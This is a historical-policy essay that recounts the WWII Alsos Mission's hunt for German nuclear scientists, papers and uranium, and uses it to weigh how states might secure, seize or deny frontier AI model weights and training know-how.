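# The Alsos Mission as a precedent for securing frontier AI model weights and training know-how

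## What the Alsos Mission was and what an AI developer has to protect

The Alsos Mission was an Allied unit of soldiers, intelligence officers and scientists that followed the front through Italy, France and Germany between late 1943 and October 1945. Its job was to find out how far Germany had got towards an atomic bomb and, later, to carry off what remained of the German effort before the Soviet Union or France could. Houghton (2013) recounts in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, that in April 1945 an Alsos team drove into the small German town of Haigerloch and found an experimental nuclear reactor in a cave in a cliff. The mission also found the reactor's uranium buried in a nearby field and most of the physicists in two neighbouring towns.

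A team like Alsos sent to an AI company today would look for the files that hold a trained model, the code and notes that explain how to train the next one, and the people who wrote them. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Governments now have to ask whether a rival state could take these things, and whether they could take a rival's.

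Few if any writers have compared the two cases at length, so most of the parallels between them are inference. Alsos was one operation, against a weak programme, in a country whose armies were collapsing, so it can't show whether a seizure of AI assets would work. It can help identify the conditions that mattered in 1945, such as who controlled the ground and whether anyone could copy what the mission sought. A reader can then check whether those conditions hold for an AI company.

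### Fission and the fear of a German bomb

In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, who had worked with the physicist Lise Meitner, reported that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. The split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If enough uranium of the right kind is close together, this chain reaction sustains itself and causes an explosion. A slower chain reaction in a reactor produces a new element, plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

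Neither route was easy. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which is scarce and must be separated from the uranium-238 that makes up nearly all natural uranium. A reactor needs a moderator, a substance such as heavy water or graphite that slows neutrons so they are more likely to split a nucleus. A bomb programme therefore consisted largely of things that someone could, in principle, find: ore, heavy water, reactors, separation plants, and the fairly small number of people who understood them.

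The basic theory was already in print. In June 1939 the German physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed the possibility of atomic weapons in a journal that circulated in Britain and the United States. In March 1940 Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists in Britain, wrote a memorandum on how a bomb might work. They had no information that anyone else had the same idea, but they reasoned that since "all the theoretical data bearing on this problem are published", Germany might well be building the weapon (Frisch and Peierls, 1940, *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, they also wanted their paper to stay secret in case nobody in Germany had thought of the idea.

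American scientists had more specific reasons to worry. Germany held the uranium mines at Joachimsthal in Czechoslovakia and had captured Europe's only working heavy-water plant, in Norway. It had access to cyclotrons, machines for probing the nucleus, in Paris and Copenhagen. Werner Heisenberg, whom American physicists took to be the one man who could lead a German project, had toured the United States in the summer of 1939, turned down several job offers and gone home. Guesses at the German lead ranged from six months to three years. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, one of the physicists leading the American work, wrote that he did not see "how we can catch up with the Germans" unless they had overlooked something or military action delayed them. According to the Department of Energy's *Atomic Rivals and the Alsos Mission*, the people running the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme,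 firmly believed for most of the war that they were in a race.

In fact, the Germans had more or less dropped out of the race to build a bomb. That same June, their uranium committee decided that separating isotopes was too difficult in wartime and turned to reactors for ships. Heisenberg later put the total cost of German nuclear research at about 5 million marks, against perhaps 200 or 300 million for rockets. Houghton nevertheless judges the American fear reasonable on the evidence of 1942, and that seems right. Most of the evidence about what Germany was able to do was sound, but hardly any of it could show outsiders what Germany had decided to do.

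### Who ran the mission, and whom it was racing

General George Marshall, the US Army's Chief of Staff, proposed the mission in the autumn of 1943. Ordinary military intelligence could not carry it out because the Manhattan Project was so secret that nobody could tell its officers what to look for. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014) reproduces part of Marshall's memo, which called for a small group of scientists with a military escort to study enemy progress "without disclosing our interest in any particular field". Brigadier General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, chose the scientists, and Army intelligence supplied the soldiers. Boris Pash, a counter-intelligence officer, commanded the mission, and the Dutch-born physicist Samuel Goudsmit became its scientific chief.

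The United States was guarding its atomic work against the Soviet Union as well as Germany. Before Alsos, Pash had investigated Soviet espionage at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California, where his agents found that several staff members had passed secrets to a local Communist Party leader. The Soviet Union was an ally against Germany, but Groves had other reasons to suspect it. In January 1943 Soviet buyers asked for twenty-five pounds of uranium. Groves eventually agreed to send one kilogram of poor-quality metal, but did not deliver it until February 1945. American scientists who visited Moscow reported that the Soviets had a cyclotron and that their hosts were very curious. John Lansdale, a security officer who worked for Groves, wrote afterwards that "from the beginning, Russia was regarded, from an intelligence standpoint, as an enemy."

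France became a rival because of one physicist, Frédéric Joliot-Curie. He was the country's leading nuclear scientist, and he joined the Communist Party in the spring of 1944 and then became director of scientific research in the new French government. Groves assumed that anything France learned would reach Moscow, and Houghton notes that he was correct. Some knowledge of the Allied project had already reached Paris. In November 1944 Hans von Halban, a French scientist who had worked on it, visited Joliot-Curie and told him a good deal about it. The Americans shipped uranium out of a French government arsenal at Toulouse without telling the French (Quinn 2014, *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*). By the spring of 1945 the French army was advancing on Haigerloch, which lay in France's future occupation zone, and the Alsos team was trying to get there first.

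### What a frontier developer holds

Current AI models pass their input through layers of simple connected units. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's *weights* as the strengths of the connections between these units. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. The finished weights are numbers stored in files, and anyone with those files and enough suitable computers can run the model.

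To make model weights, developers first gather text, images and other data, then filter it and remove duplicates. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model with chosen examples and with rewards for good answers. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In the field, *compute* means the chips and the software and infrastructure that keep them running.

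*Training know-how* is the knowledge of how to carry out those steps well, including methods, code, data recipes and experience. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND, call much of it "algorithmic insights" and stress how scattered it is. A single training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document and in its inventors' memories, so a thief can steal the code, steal the document or get an inventor to talk. Some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The study's example is the attention mechanism, which is central to the transformer, the network design that most leading models use. Know-how also includes *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that people have gained through practice and have not written down or cannot fully write down.

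Know-how can be more valuable than a model. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues caution that a method is of little use to someone who lacks the chips, data and engineers to apply it, except perhaps to sell on. Know-how also loses its value, in some cases within weeks, as other researchers find the same method or a better one.

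| What the developer holds | Form | Nearest thing in Germany in 1945 |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Files | Nothing close; a finished bomb, had there been one |
| Training code, data recipes, internal notes | Files | Research reports and letters |
| Training data | Files, often very large | Uranium ore and heavy water |
| Chips and data centres | Objects | The reactor and the cyclotron |
| Unwritten skill and judgement | People | Heisenberg, Hahn and their colleagues |

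The matches in the last column are loose, and the row for training data is the loosest. When Allied trucks took a ton of ore, Germany had a ton less, but copying a file leaves the original in place. *Custody* means exclusive control over an asset or a person. Possessing a reactor more or less automatically gave custody of it, but possessing weights does so only if the holder can be sure that no other copy exists.

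A rival can also get some of a model's ability without obtaining anything in the table. *Distillation* means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher, without needing the teacher's weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on the step-by-step reasoning of its own large one, but anyone who can put enough questions to another company's model can attempt the same. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) warned against overstating the importance of distillation. She said it gives Chinese companies a clear boost, but several other factors matter at least as much, including real innovation by Chinese engineers. She added that hackers and insiders could also expose models, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware.

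Some developers release *open-weight models*, whose weights anyone may download. Users of a closed-weight model can reach it only through the company's own service. Seizing the weights of an open-weight model would be pointless, but the know-how behind it may still be private.

### Assessment, denial and use

*Field seizure* means taking records, equipment or people on the spot, under the protection of armed forces that control the place or are entering it. Alsos did this for three purposes, which have different requirements.

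*Assessment* is learning how far the rival has got. In Strasbourg, in November 1944, the mission captured the papers of a group of German physicists. Many were ordinary letters and memos between colleagues, and Goudsmit's team worked out from them that Germany had only lately begun its reactor experiments and had separated no useful amount of uranium-235. Houghton recounts that when General Eisenhower's chief of staff asked Vannevar Bush, who headed American war research, whether to speed up the advance even if it meant heavier casualties, Bush could answer that there would be no German bomb. A copy is as useful for assessment as an original, even if others have copies too.

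*Denial* means keeping the assets from third parties. The Auergesellschaft works at Oranienburg, north of Berlin, processed uranium and lay in the future Soviet zone, which Alsos could not reach first. Groves asked for an air raid instead, and on 15 March 1945 a force of 612 bombers wrecked the plant without any American setting foot in it. Destroying a factory is enough to deny it to others, but denying them a file means dealing with every copy.

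*Use* means putting the assets to work oneself. In Belgium and at Toulouse the mission recovered a little over a hundred tons of uranium that had belonged to a Belgian mining company, and Pash later learned that it went into the Hiroshima bomb. The ore was useful because the United States had already built the plants to process it. Unlike ore, weights need no further processing, but they too are useless to someone without the computers to run them.

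One operation can serve some of these aims and fail at the rest. Secretly copying a rival's weights would serve assessment and use but not denial. Wiping the rival's servers might achieve denial for a time, but it would not serve assessment or use.

### Two ways to read the precedent

On one reading, the German side of the story is a lesson for a state that wants to protect its own AI assets. The Germans had moved their institutes out of Berlin into villages and buried the uranium. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's closest colleagues, had sunk a metal drum of secret papers in a cesspool behind his house. The concealment failed within a few days because the people who had hidden everything were in Allied hands and talked.

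Joliot-Curie had done much better in 1940. As the German army approached, he sent several colleagues to Britain with two grams of radium, all the research reports and France's entire stock of heavy water, then the largest in the world. Present-day efforts to guard AI assets mostly involve fortifying them where they are. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that would run models behind strict internal partitions and one-way data links to guard against hostile states. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* argues that developers cannot manage this alone and the state should help. A government that took custody of a domestic company's models for safekeeping would also fit this reading.

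The other reading puts the state in Pash's position, taking a rival's assets. It relies on the Allied side of the record, but the Allies had advantages that no government has in peacetime, above all an army about to occupy the laboratories. Without such an army, a government is left with hacking, recruiting insiders and offering people jobs, none of which is field seizure.

Easy copying makes model weights harder to protect and harder to deny to a rival. It helps thieves, who need to get only one copy out to defeat a defender. It also lets a rival scatter its weights before anyone arrives to take them, and a state trying to deny the rival those weights fails if even one copy is left behind.

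## How the Alsos teams worked, 1943 to 1945

### A trial run in Italy

The mission began with sixteen people: Pash, an executive officer for the paperwork, four scientists, four interpreters and six counter-intelligence agents. Houghton, who worked from Pash's progress reports and the Manhattan Project's files, found that only one of the scientists, James Fisk of Bell Laboratories, had a full briefing on the atomic purpose. The others thought they were surveying Italian and German military science in general. They did that work too, and it served as the cover. Vannevar Bush wanted to add an aircraft engineer to strengthen the cover, but Groves refused, probably because each extra member was another person who might talk. Groves did accept a naval officer, provided the man was under his control.

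The code name was a small lapse in secrecy. *Alsos* is Greek for "grove," and according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Groves was furious when he found out. He kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention.

According to Quinn, Pash's entire guidance was "Play it by ear… Don't step on anyone's toes." Pash also carried a letter from the Secretary of War asking Eisenhower for every assistance, and he had permission to communicate directly with Washington, which was unusual for a lieutenant colonel. He needed both because the mission had no transport, rations or troops of its own and had to ask for them from officers who could not know what they were for. In Brindisi, Brigadier General Maxwell Taylor refused to help until he had heard the whole story. Taylor's superior returned the next day, and the help arrived after Pash told him more than he had told Taylor.

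The scientists then interviewed whoever they could find in southern Italy and learned next to nothing about uranium. A Belgian physicist in Algiers passed on gossip that Fisk thought out of date. One Naples professor said that Edoardo Amaldi, a former collaborator of Enrico Fermi, had told him the Germans had tried a nuclear explosive and failed. Amaldi was in Rome, behind the German lines. Pash joined S-Force to reach him. This column, built around a British armoured-car squadron, was to carry technical specialists into the city with the first troops. He wrote to Washington that by the time his report arrived he would "either be in Rome or will be dead, or maybe both". Then the Allied landing at Anzio stalled, and by early March 1944 the whole team was back in the United States.

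Lansdale afterwards called the Italian venture a "training process". Houghton's evidence that Lansdale and Groves had expected little from Italy from the start suggests this was more than an excuse for failure. Bush was pleased with what the team had learned about other subjects, and the mission was revived.

### What changed before France

Fisk came home complaining that Pash did not understand the science, showed his letters of introduction unnecessarily, and took risks where there was little to learn. Pash nearly lost his command over these complaints. Army intelligence settled the matter by dividing the authority. A scientific chief would choose the targets and decide whom to question, and Pash would get him there. This arrangement seems to have worked. In his final report Goudsmit wrote, "Never did the military group question the judgment of the scientific group" about a target's importance.

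The army also made the unit permanent. Its intelligence chief, Major General Clayton Bissell, argued that retreating troops and looters destroy scientific evidence within days, so a team had to exist before the chance to collect it came up.

Goudsmit took the scientific post in May 1944. He spoke Dutch, French and German and knew most of the physicists he would be looking for. He had spent the war on radar and knew nothing about the progress of the American bomb, so he could not reveal its secrets if the Germans caught him. He called himself "expendable". According to HistoryNet, the committee that interviewed him described the job as a general study of German science, and a major told him privately afterwards that it was really about the atomic bomb.

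That May the mission began drawing up its target lists. According to a profile of Pash in MR Online (2018), they covered factories, laboratories, uranium caches and, most importantly, the addresses of eminent German physicists. The Manhattan Project's liaison office in London, under Horace Calvert, did much of the groundwork. His staff interviewed refugee scientists and read German physics journals for names and places. They also had aircraft photograph the waste heaps at the Joachimsthal uranium mines to estimate output from the size of the heaps. Goudsmit wanted to know which subjects German scientists still published on freely, because the missing subjects might be the ones that had become secret.

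The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, worked on the same problem from Switzerland. It asked Allen Dulles, its representative in Bern, to locate thirty-three scientists, each with a code name (Heisenberg's was "Christopher"). The best source was Paul Scherrer, a Zurich physicist who had known Heisenberg for two decades. In the spring of 1944, Scherrer reported that the Germans were moving their institutes into the countryside and building a laboratory near Hechingen. He had named the right town, but the Americans could not yet judge how reliable his report was, and they did not reach Hechingen for another year.

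Eisenhower's headquarters set up a committee to rank all requests for technical intelligence, which would have made Alsos wait its turn. Pash got himself, Calvert, Goudsmit and the mission's senior naval scientist onto the committee, then persuaded Eisenhower's chief of staff, Bedell Smith, to let atomic requests bypass it.

### Rome, Paris, Strasbourg

Rome fell on 4 June 1944. Pash went in the next morning, while Germans still held the northern half of the city, and found Amaldi at home. No scientist joined him for two weeks, so he could secure the laboratories but not interpret what was in them. In the meantime, the scientific work fell to Moe Berg, an OSS agent and former baseball catcher who had taught himself some quantum theory for the purpose. Amaldi's colleague Gian Carlo Wick showed Berg a letter in which Heisenberg mentioned that his laboratory had moved to a "woody region" in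 southern Germany.

In August the mission followed a report that Joliot-Curie was at his holiday house in Brittany. The house was empty, and even the furniture was gone. At the nearby University of Rennes, Calvert and an interpreter searched the offices one by one and collected catalogues and German publications dated as late as March 1944. These mentioned several places, including Strasbourg, where the Germans had founded a new university.

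On 25 August Pash, Calvert and two agents drove into Paris behind three French tanks. Snipers turned them back twice before they reached Joliot-Curie's laboratory at the Collège de France at about five in the afternoon. (HistoryNet gives the destination as the Radium Institute, but Pash gave it as the Collège in a report written within a fortnight.) Goudsmit concluded that Joliot-Curie knew nothing about what was happening in Germany. But Joliot-Curie could name the Germans who had come to work with his cyclotron, including several physicists already on the list.

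The OSS in Paris then supplied a catalogue of the University of Strasbourg that listed Weizsäcker and two other atomic physicists, Rudolf Fleischmann and Werner Maurer, among the staff. In late September, Dutch scientists at the Philips laboratory in Eindhoven told the mission that the company had built special equipment for atomic research at Strasbourg. Each lead was weak alone, but together they let Goudsmit and Pash identify Strasbourg as a target two months before the front reached it.

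Pash entered Strasbourg on 25 November with the first members of the mission and T-Force, the Allied unit that went into captured cities with the first troops to secure listed technical and intelligence targets. He posted guards at the university and went to the physicists' homes, but all of them were out. Later that day he questioned a minor scientist from his list, who revealed nothing but then asked if he could go to the city hospital in the morning, where he did some of his laboratory work. The next morning Pash went to the hospital director's office and demanded to see Fleischmann's atomic laboratory, though he had no real evidence that it existed. The director led him to a separate wing, where Fleischmann and five colleagues were posing as medical staff. Weizsäcker had already left the city.

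The prisoners refused to talk, and Weizsäcker's secretary knew nothing useful. The mission learned far more from the papers left behind. They convinced Goudsmit that there was no German bomb and showed him where to go next. A sheet of letterhead from Heisenberg's institute gave its new address and telephone number in Hechingen. Letters placed Hahn in Tailfingen and other work in Stadtilm and Bisingen, and mentioned caves at Haigerloch. In January, when a German offensive threatened to retake Strasbourg, Pash moved the captured papers out, removed or destroyed anything that would have revealed the mission's purpose, and left.

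The Americans made one attempt to reach Heisenberg ahead of the army. On 18 December 1944 he gave a lecture in Zurich at Scherrer's invitation, and Berg sat in the audience with a pistol. Major Robert Furman, Groves's chief officer for foreign intelligence, had ordered Berg to kill Heisenberg if he became convinced that Germany was close to a bomb. Berg didn't know enough physics to follow the lecture. At dinner afterwards he heard Heisenberg say that Germany would almost certainly lose the war. Berg walked back with him and let him go. A lone agent on neutral ground could assess Heisenberg or kill him, but could hardly bring back the man or his files.

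### From assessment to denial

Furman had expected to close the mission once it was clear that Germany had no bomb, and Goudsmit wrote to his wife that he might be home around Christmas. But in January 1945 the mission received its own allotment of staff and equipment for the first time, and by February it had forward bases at Strasbourg and Aachen. From then on it worked mostly to keep German nuclear scientists, records and materials from other countries.

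At the end of March, the physicist Walther Bothe received Goudsmit willingly in Heidelberg and confirmed the addresses from Strasbourg. Hahn was in Tailfingen, Heisenberg in Hechingen, and the reactor had gone from Berlin to Haigerloch. In early April the mission reached Stadtilm, where it found several physicists and their families, and the beginnings of an army reactor in the cellar of an old schoolhouse. Two days earlier, the Gestapo had taken Kurt Diebner, who had worked there, south with his papers.

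### The uranium

The mission traced the uranium mostly through business records. In September 1944 it reached the offices of Union Minière, the Belgian company whose mines in the Congo supplied most of Europe's ore. The head of the company's uranium department said that the Germans had bought less than a ton of refined uranium a month before the war, and that their orders had risen sharply since the occupation. More than 1,000 tons had gone to Germany. About 150 tons were last reported at the company's plant in Olen.

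Pash searched Olen from 19 to 25 September, at times within 200 yards of the German lines, and found 68 tons. The other 80 tons or so had gone to France just before the German invasion in 1940. The freight cars were hard to trace four years later, and some of the leads were thin. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History quotes Furman's recollection of looking into a report that an old lady had seen a trainload of barrels marked "Uranium Oxide". At the arsenal in Toulouse, the team identified the right barrels with a Geiger counter. That find is usually put at 31 tons, which leaves about 49 tons that nobody ever located. Houghton says only that the team found about half of what was missing.

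The ore that had reached Germany turned up in April 1945 in sheds at a plant outside Stassfurt, where Calvert had worked out it was. American troops had just taken the area, but it lay in the zone the Allies had allotted to the Soviet Union. Lansdale and Pash went with Sir Charles Hambro, Britain's adviser on raw materials, to ask permission from the American army group that held the ground. Its intelligence chief worried about the Russians, but its commander, Omar Bradley, said "to hell with the Russians" and gave permission.

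*Military Service* (Lansdale 1987), a memoir based partly on Lansdale's wartime notes, describes how the team removed the ore. Bombs and looters had wrecked the plant, but a copy of the inventory survived, so the team knew what it was looking for. Many of the barrels had rotted or burst, so Lansdale took 10,000 paper bags from a factory that made them. He borrowed two truck companies to carry the ore to Hildesheim, inside the future American-British area. The trucks moved roughly 1,000 tons in 260 trips over about ten days.

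| Place | Date | Recovered | How the mission knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olen, Belgium | September 1944 | 68 tons | Union Minière's staff |
| Toulouse, France | October 1944 | 31 tons | Papers on the 1940 shipment |
| Stadtilm, Germany | April 1945 | 8 tons of uranium oxide | Letters found in Strasbourg |
| Stassfurt, Germany | April 1945 | About 1,000 tons | Belgian leads and Calvert's intelligence |
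| Haigerloch, Germany | 26 April 1945 | About 1.5 tons of metal | Captured physicists |

### The French zone and the price of secrecy

The towns that mattered most (Hechingen, Haigerloch, Tailfingen and Bisingen) lay in territory promised to France. On 3 April 1945 Groves asked the Secretary of War to have the boundary moved. The State Department, which was handling the occupation zones, refused to act without knowing the reason. Groves wouldn't give one because he thought telling the State Department was the quickest way to get a secret to the enemy.

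Groves asked the army for a raid. The plan, Operation Harborage, was for American troops to cut across the front of the advancing French, hold the area long enough to take the people and records, and destroy the rest. Lansdale took the plan to Eisenhower's headquarters on 8 April, where Smith told him, "we can't fight the French much as I would like to." The staff estimated that it would take three divisions, two of them armoured, plus the 13th Airborne Division, and Smith would not recommend it. Instead, the airborne division would stand ready to drop in, ostensibly to support the French, and if nothing else worked, bombers would destroy the sites.

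Once Eisenhower had decided to halt short of Berlin, headquarters approved the operation after all on 14 April. The planners scheduled an airborne drop for 22 April but cancelled it on the 19th. By then the intelligence chief of the American Sixth Army Group, to the south, had concluded that the Germans barely held the area.

Houghton thinks the French would probably have refused to move the boundary even if Groves had explained the request, because the exiled Vichy government was in the disputed territory and they badly wanted to reach it. Still, Groves's silence meant that nobody could try the easier option of negotiating first, and Eisenhower's headquarters spent a week planning to use an armoured corps to outmanoeuvre its French allies.

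### Operation Big, 20 April to 3 May 1945

What replaced Harborage was much smaller. On 20 April the French captured an intact bridge over the river Neckar at Horb, and Pash set out with two armoured cars, some jeeps with machine guns, and the 1269th Engineer Combat Battalion. (Houghton dates the start a day later, when the Americans learned that the French had gone past the line where they were supposed to stop.)

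French troops reached Haigerloch before the Americans, although most accounts, including Houghton's, have the Americans arriving first. Thorwart and Fechter (2001), in *Haigerloch Cave Survived the War*, report that the French army entered the town on Sunday 22 April and took no notice of the laboratory under the cliff. Pash's main force arrived on the 23rd, shot open a bolted door and found the laboratory.

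The reactor used heavy water as its moderator, but Lansdale describes an atomic pile with a graphite moderator and no uranium, and Houghton repeats this. Physics Today's *Tracking the journey of a uranium cube* draws on Heisenberg's later account, in which 664 uranium cubes, each weighing about five pounds, hung in chains from a lid into a tank of heavy water. A graphite wall around the tank was there to reflect escaping neutrons back in. The Germans had removed the cubes and the water by the time Lansdale saw the reactor, so graphite would have been the most conspicuous thing left. The scientists with him measured the vessel and concluded that it was too small to have sustained a chain reaction.

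On 24 April Hambro's British party began taking the reactor apart, while the task force moved into Hechingen and occupied the old wool mill that now housed Heisenberg's institute. There they captured Weizsäcker, Karl Wirtz and Erich Bagge, among others. Heisenberg had left by bicycle some days earlier to join his family in Urfeld, in the Bavarian Alps.

The next day they reached Tailfingen. Lansdale says he picked up Otto Hahn himself. By his account, Hahn was sitting at his desk with a suitcase beside him and said in English, "I have been expecting you." In his memoir, Groves describes the same scene with two chemical engineers in Lansdale's place, and Lansdale could not explain why. French Moroccan troops entered Hechingen at about the time the Americans left, and reached Tailfingen a day after them.

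On 26 April Lansdale and two British officers questioned Hahn, Weizsäcker, Wirtz and Max von Laue. All four denied knowing where the reactor's fuel was, but after a long session Wirtz agreed to show them. The heavy water was in drums in the cellar of an old mill about five kilometres from Haigerloch, and the uranium was buried in a field that the Germans had then ploughed over. Other accounts put the cubes under hay in a barn, but Lansdale was there, and he kept a photograph of the digging and a piece of the metal. According to Physics Today's *Where in the world are Nazi Germany's uranium cubes*, the team recovered 659 cubes, five fewer than Heisenberg's design called for.

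On 27 April, before trucks took the prisoners to Heidelberg, Weizsäcker also gave up his papers, which were in a drum in a cesspool. Goudsmit had to retrieve the drum, which held a full set of reports on the atomic project and a long secret report on guided missiles.

Heisenberg, Diebner and Walther Gerlach, the coordinator of German nuclear research, were still missing. On 30 April the mission split in two. One party drove to Munich and found Gerlach on 1 May in the basement of the university's physics laboratory. He led them to Diebner, whom they picked up the next day in a village twenty miles away.

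Pash went to Urfeld to capture Heisenberg. The bridge into the town was down, so on 2 May he left the vehicles and walked over the mountains with about twenty men. They took the town without a fight and then drove off a small German force, killing two. That evening a German general came to surrender his whole division. Pash falsely claimed that his own commander was asleep just behind with a larger force, and told the general to come back in the morning. A second officer then offered the surrender of some 700 men in the surrounding hills. Pash couldn't hold that many prisoners and had reason to fear what they would do once they saw how few men he had, so he kept up the bluff a little longer and left on foot. He returned the next day over a repaired bridge with an infantry battalion and found Heisenberg in his office with his bags packed.

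The war in Europe ended five days later, and Britain went on to hold ten of the physicists at Farm Hall, an English country house. The mission then had 114 members. Houghton gives 144, but his breakdown adds up to 114. The army disbanded the mission on 15 October 1945.

### What the method depended on

Anyone using Alsos as a model for AI has to separate what the mission created from what was already there. The mission created its target list, which took the London office and the OSS months to compile and consisted more of people than of buildings. The institutes moved, but physicists kept writing to each other, so a search in Strasbourg could produce the addresses of people in four other towns.

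The mission also kept its own purpose secret, which both helped and hurt it. The French marched through Haigerloch with no idea that there was anything to look for. If Groves had told more people what he was after, someone in the French army might have known to try the bolted door. But secrecy also led to the loss of weeks on Harborage, and commanders like Taylor had to help without knowing why.

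The Alsos teams depended partly on luck to reach their targets before they were dispersed. The mission missed Diebner by two days at Stadtilm and Weizsäcker by slightly more at Strasbourg, and it eventually caught both only because Germany had run out of places to send them. In France, it failed to recover 49 tons of uranium ore because the trail was four years old.

The mission relied entirely on outside forces to control the ground. Twenty men could enter Urfeld and find Heisenberg's house, but they needed a battalion to take him away. Removing the uranium ore from Stassfurt required ten undisturbed days, borrowed trucks, guards, and a general willing to annoy the Russians. Berg had no such support in Zurich.

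The material made the job easier. A thousand tons of ore is hard to hide, and it had passed through order books, freight cars and a warehouse inventory, any of which could reveal where it was. It was also scarce, and once the trucks had taken it away, there was no copy left for the next army to find.

The German nuclear programme had few experts. When asked who was working on the problem, Bothe listed his own group and about twenty-two people outside Heidelberg: Heisenberg with ten others, a man in Leipzig whose wife assisted him, one with two assistants, and one in Vienna with five colleagues. He left out Diebner's team and a group in Hamburg, but even so Pash could remember all the important names. Groves wrote that Heisenberg alone was worth more to the Americans at that point than ten divisions of Germans. In a programme that small, one battalion could capture most of the senior people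 in ten days.

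## What the seizures achieved and what they missed

By the time the army disbanded it, the Alsos Mission had captured most of the senior German physicists, about 1,100 tons of uranium in various forms, and some 400 secret research reports. Its assessment of the German nuclear program was sound, and later evidence has mostly supported it. The mission was much less successful at keeping materials and expertise from the Soviet Union than the size of the haul suggests, because Soviet teams searching the other side of Germany found what they needed. The United States had little use for what the mission seized, apart from the ore.

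### What the Strasbourg papers settled

The Strasbourg papers persuaded Goudsmit that the German work had not got past early experiments. He later wrote that the evidence "proved definitely that Germany had no atom bomb" and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time.

Some Allied scientists guessed from German publications, without a raid, that Germany was not close to a bomb. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) counts some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays that German scientists published during the war. Heisenberg, Hahn and Bothe wrote some of them, and a bomb project would hardly have been possible without at least one of these three. Rudolf Peierls went through the German journals for the British in the first years of the war and found the results reassuring. Soviet physicists drew the same conclusion from a book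 on cosmic radiation that Heisenberg had published. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, wrote to Furman about a German paper on uranium-238. The paper suggested that the Germans were far behind, but Oppenheimer warned that they might be feigning ignorance.

Nobody could rule out a German atomic bomb from published journals alone. Weizsäcker and his colleagues had no reason to mislead each other in private letters, so the captured papers were stronger evidence. The mission's work in Strasbourg mostly added confidence, which Bush needed to tell Eisenhower's headquarters that it did not have to sacrifice lives for a faster advance.

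That confidence weakened about three weeks later, when the German army surprised the Allies in the Ardennes, beginning the Battle of the Bulge. Allied intelligence had failed to foresee the attack, which cast doubt on its other reassuring findings, including those of Alsos. When a V-2, the German ballistic missile, did suspiciously heavy damage near Antwerp, the mission sent a four-man team under its deputy commander, George Eckman. Fred Wardenburg, one of the mission's scientists, had to confirm that the blast was not a small nuclear explosion. Rumours of a German bomb were still circulating in March 1945. On 16 March, Groves wrote to Bissell that the Strasbourg results tended to confirm that "the Germans are now behind us."

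The German project was further behind than Goudsmit knew. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, put its workforce at under a hundred people, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. They estimate that it cost about 10 million marks, roughly a thousandth of what the Manhattan Project spent. Heisenberg's figure was 5 million. After seeing the cave at Haigerloch and the wool mill at Hechingen, Goudsmit wondered whether his government had spent more on the intelligence mission than the Germans had spent on the whole project.

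### Why the American project went on

Fear of a German bomb had been one of the main reasons for starting the Manhattan Project. By the end of 1944 that reason had more or less gone, but the project continued at full speed. Popp and colleagues think this was partly because so much money and effort had gone into it that there was no question of stopping. The workforce had peaked at about 125,000 that summer, and the first big plutonium reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, had started up in September. The United States was also still fighting Japan when Germany surrendered. Lansdale's remark that the security staff had regarded Russia as an enemy from the beginning suggests another motive, although it is hard to say how much it influenced the people who made the decisions.

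By the time Alsos learned in 1944 that Germany was behind, the United States had already built its bomb factories and had other reasons to use them. This is discouraging for people who hope that better intelligence would calm an AI race by letting a government slow down once it learned its rival was behind, though it is only one case, and a wartime one.

### Oranienburg and the uranium the Soviet Union found

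In March 1945, 612 bombers dropped some 1,500 tons of high explosive and 178 tons of incendiaries on the Auergesellschaft plant at Oranienburg, but the raid did not keep the uranium from the Soviet Union. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000), written by a physicist from one of Russia's nuclear weapons centres, reports that Soviet searchers found nearly 100 tons of fairly pure uranium oxide there, along with the technical specifications, the contracts and descriptions of the process. Nikolaus Riehl, the company's chief scientist, watched crews remove "everything that was not nailed down or riveted."

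Lavrenty Beria, the head of the Soviet security service (the NKVD), proposed an operation much like Alsos to Stalin on 23 March 1945. The operation took close to 40 scientists from a Soviet atomic programme whose only laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. Oleynikov thinks work in Moscow must have almost stopped for two months. The main group reached Berlin on 3 May and went to Heisenberg's old institute the next day. Most of the equipment had gone south to Hechingen, but the deputy director had never received the order to destroy the archive, so the Soviet team got a complete description of the German project. Alsos had spent months trying to keep such papers out of Soviet hands, but the papers turned out not to matter very much, since Soviet reactor theory was already ahead of the German work in places.

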